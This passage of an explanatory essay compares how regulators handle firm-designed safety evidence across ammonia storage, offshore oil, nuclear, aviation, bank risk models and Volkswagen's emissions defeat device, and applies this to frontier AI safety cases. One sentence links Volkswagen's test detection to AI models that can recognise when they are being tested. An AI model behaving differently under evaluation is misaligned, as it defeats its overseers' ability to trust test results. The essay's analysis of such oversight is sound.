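# Self-designed compliance evidence and whether AI labs can grade their own safety cases

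## What does it mean for a firm to design its own evidence of compliance?

Self-designed compliance evidence is evidence that a firm has met a requirement, where the firm chose the form of the evidence, the tests and the metrics. It appears wherever a regulator sets a goal and lets firms decide how to show they have met it. Aircraft makers and offshore oil operators have long worked this way. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now do something similar. Before releasing a model, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI may write a structured argument that the model is safe enough, choose the experiments behind it, and decide for itself whether the argument succeeds.

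The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* defines a regulation as a binding command, as opposed to a guideline or an aspiration, and the regulator as the government body that issues the command, monitors compliance and applies the consequences. Many of AI developers' safety commitments are not regulation in this sense, because the developers wrote them and no government body enforces them.

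### Three ways to protect workers from a gas

Some factories store tanks of ammonia, which is toxic to breathe, and use it to make their products. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers at these factories in three ways.

A prescriptive rule tells a firm which measures to take. Most of the ammonia storage standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) is prescriptive. The employer must put tanks outdoors or in a building meant for them, and must keep permanent tanks at least 50 feet from a source of drinking water. Stationary storage sites must also have at least two suitable gas masks, as OSHA (1998) noted in a letter. An inspector can check all of this by measuring and counting, but won't learn how much ammonia the workers breathe.

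Performance-based regulation sets a required outcome and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For ammonia, OSHA's *TABLE Z-1 Limits for Air Contaminants* gives a limit of 50 parts per million in the air, which a factory may meet with better seals, stronger fans or a different process. According to *Ammonia*, a page from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, this limit is an average over eight hours, so a worker who spends four hours at 100 parts per million and four in clean air is exactly at the limit. In 1989 OSHA tried to replace the average with a limit of 35 parts per million over fifteen minutes, but an appeals court sent the rule back and it is not in force.

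Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for a risk and manage it, without prescribing specific measures or a measured outcome. Exposure limits do little to prevent rare, sudden releases, such as a tank bursting once in forty years. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and in 1992 OSHA adopted a standard for sudden releases (a later edition is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, OSHA, 2002). *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes what the standard requires. The firm analyses what could go wrong in each process and ranks the processes by, among other things, how many workers an accident could affect. It then identifies possible safeguards, such as alarms or valves, which OSHA does not choose for it, and writes operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies.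 It certifies those procedures every year and audits its own compliance every three years.

Coglianese and Lazer classify the approaches by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Management-based rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules (which they call technology-based) to action, and performance-based rules to output. In practice, regulators combine them. For example, an OSHA bulletin lists both the storage standard and the process safety standard among the rules for ammonia systems. The labels are also used inconsistently outside the scholarly literature. The National Academies note that some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a duty to run a management programme.

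Rules differ in how much they settle about what counts as evidence of compliance. If the law requires two gas masks, a firm complies by having two gas masks, and they are the evidence. If the law limits ammonia in the air, someone has to measure the air, and people may argue about where to put the meter, but everyone knows what kind of fact would settle the matter. Evidence is harder to specify when nobody can measure the outcome. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of regulators and researchers, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) distinguish standards that rest on measurement, such as limits on smokestack emissions tracked by a continuous monitor, from standards that rest on prediction, such as those that use computer simulations of nuclear plants. Nobody can wait for a meltdown to find out whether a plant met its standard, so somebody has to build a model, choose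 the data for it and decide how large a safety margin is enough.

Under flexible regulation, the firm usually designs its own evidence of compliance. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm presents or interprets its models and data so that its approach looks sound, although a disinterested reader would find problems. A firm can do this without lying, simply by resolving each doubtful choice in the direction it already hoped for.

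For Coglianese and Lazer, the case for such an arrangement depends on what government can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure the outcome cheaply, it can set a performance standard. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. Management-based regulation is best justified where neither condition holds, because there the firm knows far more than the regulator about which measures would work. Frontier AI seems to fit this description. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the systems as novel, fast-changing and without standard designs, and locates most of the expertise inside the companies. A regulator might therefore have to let firms choose their methods, but that does not guarantee that they will choose well. Coglianese and Lazer add that firms probably will not carry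 out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator finds a way to make them.

### Who does what

The term "self-regulation" is too broad to be much use here, because people often apply it to all of these arrangements. Coglianese and Lazer list "enforced self-regulation" and "mandated self-regulation" among other scholars' names for management-based rules, under which a government agency oversees the firm. Buhl and colleagues use "self-regulation" for companies' internal policies, voluntary commitments and industry guidelines, which may involve no agency at all. It is clearer to ask who sets the goal, who chooses the means and the evidence, who judges the evidence, and who can refuse permission or punish.

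An American meat plant designs nearly all of its own evidence of compliance, but the US Department of Agriculture grades it. Since 1996 the department has required each plant to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and choose the procedures for verifying that it stays within the limit. The department publishes guides, but they are not binding. Its inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The department does not approve plans in advance, but it can later find a plant in violation, either because the plan is inadequate or because contaminated meat left the plant.

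| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Chooses means and evidence | Judges the evidence | Can refuse or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia exposure limit | OSHA | The factory chooses the means; the limit largely settles the evidence | OSHA | OSHA |
| Meat-plant safety plan | Department of Agriculture | The plant | Government inspectors | The department, after the fact |
| Massachusetts plan for reducing toxic chemicals | The state | The factory | A planner with state authorisation | The state, over the duty to plan |
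| Nuclear plant's safety argument | The regulator | The operator | The regulator | The regulator, before it grants a licence |
| AI developer's internal safety argument | The developer | The developer | The developer's review team | The developer's leadership |

A firm grades its own work when it both chooses the evidence and judges it. A firm that only chooses the evidence is like a doctoral student, who picks the topic and method but whose thesis examiners still judge.

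The Massachusetts law has a different weakness. An outsider certifies the factory's plan, but the public cannot read the plan and the factory has no duty to carry it out, so even a competent certifier does not help much.

One small provision of the ammonia storage standard comes close to self-grading. Pumps, valves, gauges and similar devices on an ammonia system normally need approval from a recognised testing laboratory or a public authority. If none of these bodies will examine a custom-built unit, the employer may instead keep on file a document attesting that the unit is safe, following "appropriate tests". A registered engineer, or someone else with special training or experience, signs the document, which sets out the test data and the signatory's qualifications. The provision, as written in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not specify the tests or require the signatory to be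 independent of the employer. An AI developer is in much the same position as this employer, but nearly everything in frontier AI is custom-built, whereas the provision is a last resort for unusual equipment.

A regulator that formally judges the evidence may also have less control than it seems to. Participants in a workshop reported by Coglianese and colleagues pointed out that as an analysis grows more complex, fewer people can follow it. Government then either relies on outside experts or accepts the firm's analysis too readily. In the second case, the firm has in effect judged its own evidence, even though the regulator still signs the approval.

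A careful judge also cannot make up for a badly chosen goal. US regulators once required medicine containers to pass a test of child resistance, and companies complied. Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) that many adults also struggled to open the new containers, and left them open once they had managed it, which raised the risk of poisoning. The companies had not cheated. Their evidence showed exactly what the standard required, but the standard was too narrow. Regulators took years to write one that covered both children and adults.

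### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is missing, evenly balanced or otherwise insufficient.

Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal in practice when little is known about an activity's risks. Under what Coglianese and colleagues describe as "innocent until proven guilty", government must wait until a danger is obvious before it acts. Ignorance then favours the firm, because a firm that has never studied its own hazards holds no damaging evidence about them. The alternative is to treat an activity as unsafe until the firm shows otherwise. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a general version of this approach for health and environmental risks, partly because it makes firms research the risks they create. Opponents, including the legal scholar Cass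 Sunstein, call the principle paralysing and inflexible. A regulator need not settle that dispute for every activity at once. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists who has to prove compliance as one of the ways performance-based rules differ.

If a firm bears the burden of proof and the regulator has specified a test, the firm runs the test and submits the result without designing any evidence itself. If no accepted test exists, the firm has to decide for itself what would count as proof. A regulator who demands proof of safety but cannot say how to provide it is therefore asking the firm to design its own evidence, whether or not anyone thinks firms are good at this.

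There is no prospect of a simple test for the risk of rare catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a requirement that an AI system have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence by observation alone, someone would have to observe about 30 million system-years without such an event. (With a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* years is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.) The developer therefore has to argue indirectly that the risk is low enough, using evidence from things it can test.

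Requiring a firm to prove its own compliance leaves open who decides whether it has done so. If the firm also decides that, the requirement is only as strict as the firm chooses to make it.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a document in which a firm argues from evidence, step by step, that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people there to doubt that following design rules made firms think hard enough about safety as a whole.

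Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are what must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are in place. The developer must start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and argue that it is safe enough. Test results or a list of good practices the developer followed, however excellent, are therefore not a safety case without an argument for why they show that the system is safe enough.

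Safety-case regulation is hard to classify as prescriptive, performance-based or management-based. The National Academies call it management-based, presumably because the firm's legal duty is to carry out an analysis. But the analysis must reach a conclusion about an outcome, so the regulator is in effect asking the firm to show that it meets a performance standard even though nobody can measure performance.

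Usually the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker approves or rejects the system. Sometimes one body, such as a regulator, both reviews and decides. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and hard to review. Little empirical evidence exists either way, though most practitioners think the method works. Safety cases can also be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders have trouble telling whether the reviewer did a proper job, whereas anyone can find out whether a rule about gas masks exists and what it requires.

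### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model that might help a novice make a weapon capable of killing many people. The simplest defence is to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause this harm, even if someone tries to use it that way. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. A much-shortened version might look like this.

The top claim is that, for the next twelve months, the model in the company's public chat service will not give a person without scientific training meaningful help towards making such a weapon.

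1. **Sub-claim:** making the weapon involves at least one step at which untrained people fail. **Evidence:** written judgements from specialists.
2. **Sub-claim:** access to the model does not get untrained people past that step. **Evidence:** a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task, half of them with the model and the internet and half with the internet alone, and the two groups succeed about equally often.
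3. **Sub-claim:** the trial brought out the best the model can do. **Evidence:** records of testers trying better prompts, extra software tools and further training.
4. **Sub-claim:** improvements over the twelve months will stay within a stated margin. **Evidence:** a forecast from past improvements, with a commitment to write a new safety case if the model outgrows the margin.

The top claim depends on all four being true. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 81 per cent sure of all four (0.95⁴). One good reason to write the structure down is that a case can be rather weak even when each part is fairly strong.

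Suppose a reviewer notices that the volunteers had only two days with the model, while a determined person could spend six months with it, asking follow-up questions after each failure. This objection is a defeater, a specific doubt that breaks a step of the case if it holds. The trial result may be accurate, but it no longer supports sub-claim 2, and the top claim depends on sub-claim 2. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the reviewer does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The developer could run a longer trial, or it could drop the inability argument and claim instead that its safeguards would stop the misuse, which requires different evidence.

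Even in this toy case, the developer decided who counted as a novice, which harmless task could stand in for the real one, how long the trial ran, and how big a gap between the groups counted as "meaningful help". Each choice can be reasonable, but a regulator would have made them in advance under a prescriptive rule. The reviewer of a safety case has to reconstruct them afterwards, usually from the developer's own account.

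Most frontier developers would make such choices under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and responds to any it finds. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a stronger argument. It covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues argue that showing a model stays below the thresholds is not yet a safety case, because the developer must also explain why a model below them is safe enough to release. The developer set those thresholds itself, so it is then defending its own choice of goal as well as its evidence.

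## How do other industries let firms choose their evidence, and who accepts it?

An oil company in British waters writes its own safety case, much as an AI developer might, but it commits a crime if it starts production before a government regulator accepts the case. Nuclear operators in Britain and aviation firms in the European Union work under similar rules. These firms have a lot of freedom to choose their evidence, and they can draw on sources such as engineering standards and decades of equipment failure records. Their regulators employ specialists to check the evidence.

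### Offshore oil and gas in the UK

On the evening of 6 July 1988, leaking gas caught fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. gCaptain's *The Evolution of Offshore Emergency Response* (2026) recounts that the explosion damaged the control room and knocked out power and alarms. The disaster killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The failure lay in how the company handed work from one shift to the next, which a rule about the thickness of fire walls would not have caught.

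The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Until then, the Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety mostly through detailed rules and inspections, including one of Piper Alpha weeks before the fire. Cullen thought the inspections were too superficial to show whether the platform was safe. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation and have it accepted before starting work. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, he also wanted "goal-setting" regulations on matters such as fire, emergency response and structural design to underpin the safety case.

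The government also changed who judged offshore safety. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both safety and oil production. In April 1991, responsibility for safety passed to a different minister and a new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator (Barrell, 1992). *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994) reports that operating without an accepted safety case would become an offence after November 1995.

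The Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the energy ministry's environmental regulator, applies the current law, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The regulations specify what a safety case must cover. The operator has to demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each, and taken suitable measures to control them. It must also give the maximum number of people on board and describe a temporary refuge from fire and smoke, including the routes from there to the means of evacuation. The operator largely decides how to meet these requirements. It can choose its methods of analysis and engineering codes, as long as it complies with the rest of safety law, but it has to tell the regulator which codes it used.

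The operator also chooses a verifier, an independent person or firm that examines the equipment on which safety depends, such as fire pumps and shut-off valves. The verifier must not have been responsible for anything it examines, and must be far enough outside the operator's management to stay objective. It reports its findings to the operator and cannot stop the platform from operating. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the inspection scheme or the list of critical equipment, and must confirm when submitting the safety case that it has considered them.

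Only the regulator can accept an offshore safety case. An operator submits its case at least six months before it plans to start operating. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the review process. An assessment manager first reviews the case within fifteen days and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Subject specialists then read the parts relevant to them. If a specialist finds a problem, the regulator sends the operator a formal issue. The operator must answer it, and the specialist can send back an inadequate answer. The assessment manager then recommends a decision, and a separate decision maker accepts or refuses the case by day 180, or by day 90 for installations that do not produce oil or gas, such as mobile drilling rigs. Specialists need not reassess anything the regulator has already accepted, which saves a lot of work but could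 let an early mistake survive several later reviews.

If the regulator refuses to accept the safety case, the platform cannot operate. The operator may appeal to the Secretary of State, but the refusal stands in the meantime. Even after accepting a safety case, the regulator can order revisions. If it finds them unsatisfactory, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then shut down. Breaking the regulations can bring a fine or up to two years in prison. Once the safety case is accepted, the operator is also legally required to follow the procedures described in it wherever they may affect people's safety or the environment. The Massachusetts factories described earlier have no such duty to carry out their plans.

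Offshore operators can use industry records to estimate how often equipment fails. They must report oil and gas leaks to HSE, and HSE's *Offshore statistics* links to records of these leaks going back to 1992 and data on the equipment in use up to 2016. An analyst can use both to calculate a leak rate. If the records showed 20 leaks from a certain type of valve over 10,000 valve-years, the rate would be 0.002 leaks per valve per year, and a platform with 500 such valves should expect about one leak a year. An operator may argue that its valves are better than average, but a specialist can compare its figure with the industry's and ask for the reason. Frontier AI developers have no such record for their safeguards, so reviewers have much less to compare their estimates with.

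The regulator needs enough people to ask such questions. HSE's Energy Division had around 140 engineers and scientists, according to one of its job advertisements, but they also cover pipelines, mines, diving and renewable energy. Energy Voice, an industry news site, reported that HSE had around 120 inspectors for offshore oil and gas in about 2023, and four dedicated to offshore wind. Over 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks must keep to accepted safety cases, according to HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*. The staff seem to keep up. In the first quarter of 2025–26, HSE completed 46 of the 52 major-hazard assessments due, including those for onshore sites, within the agreed time. Operators pay for the work at hourly rates that the regulators set, but they cannot choose a more agreeable assessor.

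Accepting a safety case does not guarantee that a platform is well designed. In April 2025 more than 95 kilograms of gas escaped from Shell's Penguins vessel in the North Sea, less than three months after it had started up. The operators shut the plant down at once and the gas did not ignite, but HSE inspectors identified "unsuitable plant design". Under the 2015 regulations, Penguins could not lawfully have started without an accepted safety case. Shell had received advice to change the design more than six years before the leak, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change 'unsuitable' North Sea platform design* (2026), but neither the company's own analysis nor the regulator's review had removed the flaw.

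### Nuclear sites in the UK

Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). One of the licence's standard conditions requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for its operations and to identify the limits within which it must run the plant. Others require arrangements for writing safety cases and reviewing them periodically.

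The goal comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as a duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and it also applies offshore. The classic interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

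Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and a new valve would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years. The valve would prevent 0.00005 × 10 × 20 = 0.01 deaths on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is worth £20,000. A valve costing £25,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the licensee would still have to fit it, because £25,000 is not grossly more than £20,000. The licensee could reasonably refuse a valve costing £2 million. Between those figures, both the licensee and the inspector have to use judgement.

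Most of the numbers in such a calculation are the licensee's own estimates. If the licensee had put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000, the benefit would have been only £2,000, and it might not have had to buy the £25,000 valve. Inspectors therefore also check whether the plant follows established good practice, which is harder to adjust than a probability. If a case reaches a criminal court, the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

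ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition out for consultation, sets out what its inspectors should look for. Most of the principles are guidance rather than law. They cover subjects such as fault analysis, engineering and the choice of site, and ONR has compared them with standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the association of Western European nuclear regulators. A licensee may take a different approach if it shows that the result would be equally safe. It may also hire contractors to do the analysis, but the safety case must still belong to people inside the company who are directly responsible for safety.

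Under the draft, a safety case should also present its weaknesses and optimistic assumptions, which a company might prefer to leave out, along with its strengths. It should allow a margin for uncertainty. If artificial intelligence has substantially influenced the content or analysis, the licensee should say so. The draft adds that producing a safety case does not by itself make a plant safe, a lesson the Royal Air Force learned from the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

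Before a safety case reaches ONR, the licensee has to challenge it internally. Typically the team that wants to run or modify the plant writes the case, and then assessors from the same company who had no part in writing it look for errors. The most important proposals also go to a nuclear safety committee, which the licence requires and which includes members from outside the licensee's operations. The committee only advises, but a licensee that rejects its advice must tell ONR and give its reasons.

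This internal review matters because ONR's inspectors check only a sample of the safety case, concentrating on the parts where the hazard is greatest or the technology is new. An error outside the sample will probably reach the plant unless the licensee's own assessors find it. ONR has several hundred staff for about three dozen licensed sites, which is more staff per site than most regulators have, but the documents for a single power station can run to many thousands of pages.

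The evidence combines records and prediction. Licensees know from long experience how often pumps and valves fail, and they learn about incidents at other reactors through international reporting schemes. Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to calculate their likelihood from past cases, so they estimate it by combining the failure rates of the parts. They can also rely on established codes for components such as pressure vessels, because engineers have learned a good deal about what is strong enough from a century of burst boilers.

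If ONR is not satisfied, it can refuse a licence, withhold permission for the next stage of a project, or order a licensee to shut down a running plant. ONR assesses new reactor designs before anyone has applied for a licence to build one, so that companies can learn of its objections before they spend billions of pounds.

In August 2026 the government moved ONR's administrative sponsorship from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (ONR, 2026). After Piper Alpha, ministers had moved offshore safety away from the energy department. ONR still makes its own licensing decisions, so the change may not matter much, but its sponsor now has a stronger interest in seeing power stations built.

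### Aviation in the European Union

Coglianese and colleagues describe two ways of writing the same rule for railways. One requires that trackside plants not become a fire hazard, and the other that they stay at least three feet from the track. The looser rule gives railways room to innovate, but a railway may not know whether it complies until an inspector decides. Some firms, especially small ones, would rather follow an exact instruction than pay to develop their own method.

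European aviation law lets firms use a method the regulator has already said it will accept or propose their own. The binding rules are often general, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes acceptable means of compliance to go with them. An airline that follows the published method has met the rule. If it proposes an alternative means of compliance instead, it has to show that its method also meets the rule.

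First-aid kits are a simple example. The rules for commercial flights require an airliner to carry a certain number of kits, depending on how many seats it has, and to keep them accessible and up to date. The published means of compliance lists what should be inside, such as bandages, burn dressings and scissors. An airline that packs those items doesn't have to argue that its kit is adequate, but would have to justify using a different one. The number of kits is part of the rule, so an alternative means of compliance cannot reduce it.

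Commission Regulation 965/2012, which governs air operations, sets out how an airline can get approval for an alternative to the published method of complying with a rule. The airline sends its national aviation authority a full description, including any changes to its manuals, and an assessment showing that the rule is still met. The authority studies the documents and may inspect the airline. If it agrees, it notifies the airline, sends the details to EASA and informs the other member states, so a lenient authority cannot easily hide what it approves. The airline may not use the new method until it has the approval. If the authority refuses, the airline can follow the published method or submit a better proposal. The EU AI Act similarly lets developers of general-purpose models show compliance by "alternative adequate means".

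EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which EASA interprets in its guidance as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier AI example, confirming this by observation would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, which no manufacturer can complete before selling an aircraft.

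But it can test the parts. Suppose a flight control has two channels, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000 squared, or 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. This holds only if the channels fail independently. If both draw power from the same cable, the true risk could be thousands of times higher. For this reason, the specifications also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

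An aircraft manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each requirement, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test, and EASA must agree to the programme. Industry standards settle many of the details. For software, EASA recognises the DO-178C standard, which requires more checking when an error would have worse consequences. Airlines and manufacturers must also report safety incidents, and the EU collects the reports in a central database, so the assumptions behind one design can be compared with what has happened to earlier ones.

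EASA has roughly 800 staff and cannot examine every drawing and test report for a new airliner. It chooses which evidence to check itself based on how new the technology is and how serious an error would be. For the rest, it relies on the manufacturer's engineers, who work in a design organisation that EASA has approved and continues to audit. The manufacturer therefore judges some of its own evidence. The Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators certified after delegating much of the work in a similar way, is a warning of what can go wrong. But EASA decides how much to delegate, can take work back, and must certify the aircraft before it can enter airline service.

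### The firm writes, and someone else accepts

In all three industries, the firm writes the case and chooses most of the evidence, but a public authority decides whether to accept it. The firm may also choose a verifier or employ internal reviewers, who can find mistakes and embarrass management but cannot grant permission. Only the authority can do that, and it can keep the platform, reactor or aircraft out of service at great cost to the firm.

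The authority can use this power well only if it understands what it is reading. Offshore specialists can compare a claimed leak rate with the industry's record, and nuclear inspectors can test an argument against a long set of written principles. Buhl and colleagues say that developers and regulators of frontier AI still have to build the capacity to review safety cases.

The rule that someone other than the firm must accept its evidence has small exceptions. An offshore operator can revise its safety case without asking the regulator if the change is not material, and some private aircraft operators only have to notify the authority of an alternative means of compliance. The law defines these exceptions, but firms have some say in applying them. An offshore operator is usually the first to judge whether a change is material, though moving a production platform to a new location always counts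 as material, and the regulator can order a review of the safety case at any time.

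## How well has self-designed evidence worked where someone could check it?

A regulator that accepts a safety case seldom finds out whether the case was right. If a platform runs for thirty years without a disaster, the operator's analysis may have been sound, or the operator may have been lucky. Bank lending allows a much better check, because a large bank estimates the chance that each of its thousands of borrowers will default and can count a year later how many did.

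### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders take the first losses. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. The first Basel agreement, an international accord of 1988, gave each broad class of loan a fixed risk weight and required capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital however safe or risky the company was, and a bank could earn more by lending to a riskier one.

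The second Basel agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula converts that estimate into a risk weight. At a weight of 49 per cent, the German average for loans under this system, the same €10 million loan requires only €392,000 of capital. Roles were divided much as they were offshore. Supervisors had to approve each model before the bank could use it to calculate capital requirements. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and then check it against actual defaults every year.

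Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan records to study banks that calculated their capital requirements with their own models. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 did so. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under its models and others under the old fixed weights. The bank estimated default probabilities for all of these loans, but only the estimates for loans under its models affected its capital requirement. Some companies borrowed from two such banks at once, and only one of the two could lower its requirement by rating the company safe.

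For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected capital. The averages for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

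The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the risks were higher than reported. If they had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital by a rough calculation, an increase of 76 per cent over what they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans.

The financial crisis does not seem to fully explain the gap. A model built on good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one, but the gap persisted through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or slightly too high. A winner's curse is another possible explanation. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so a bank could unintentionally end up lending to companies whose risk its model underestimates. Behn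 and colleagues cannot exclude this, but they also found that banks with less capital to spare gave lower default estimates for the same company, as one would expect if the banks were responding to the rules.

They do not accuse the banks of fraud. The banks did not cut their existing estimates when a group of loans moved to the new system, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. The errors were worst in new loans, where a loan officer could, for instance, leave out an unfavourable impression of a company's managers and no supervisor could easily tell. The models predicted which borrowers would default better than the unapproved models did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk.

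American evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examines large loans that several banks made jointly, each of which had to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. It compares 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for each loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, and another's averaged 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, especially for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

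Plosser and Santos compared banks with each other, not with actual defaults, so a bank with estimates below the median might have been the accurate one. Banks can also disagree honestly. In a Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks, default estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently higher or lower than the others'. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace such differences to the banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. It is harder for honest disagreement to explain the link with low capital, and the German comparison with actual defaults is even stronger evidence.

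Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from its models. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, agreed in 2017 that a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the standard weights. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. The EU began phasing in this floor in 2025.

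The floor does not make the estimates more accurate, and a bank whose loans are very safe gets no credit for having risk below the floor. But it works even if supervisors cannot tell which banks are being optimistic. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors would have solved the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would have adapted their lending to those models too.

### Volkswagen and a test it could recognise

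The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), not Volkswagen, prescribed the test for whether the company's cars met American limits on nitrogen oxide emissions. In this laboratory test, a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. Manufacturers usually ran the test themselves, and the EPA repeated it on a sample of cars.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, it tracked the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. Steering was a useful signal because a car being tested on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully when the readings matched the test and cut them back on the road, where emissions reached up to 40 times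 the legal limit. An honest inspector who repeated the official test would have got the same clean result. AI developers face a related difficulty with models that can detect when they are being tested.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed the problem without looking for fraud. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. When California's air regulator investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

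Coglianese notes in his essay for The Regulatory Review that Volkswagen had evaded the standard for seven years. He treats such evasion as one of four dangers of performance standards. The second is that firms may meet the letter of a standard in ways that do little for its purpose. The third is tunnel vision, when a regulator writes a standard around one goal and firms sacrifice another to meet it, as with the medicine containers that adults could not open. Similarly, early American air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, and bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. The fourth is conflict. Environmental groups and businesses have often taken the EPA to court over flexible standards, although supporters expect such standards to make regulation less adversarial.

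New Zealand's building standards required buildings to be durable and stable but did not mention keeping out rain, and builders chose cheaper materials that met the standards. Tens of thousands of homes may have rotted as a result, according to Bennear and Coglianese in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying an airliner to engineers on the manufacturer's payroll, who act for the FAA when they approve a design.

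The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

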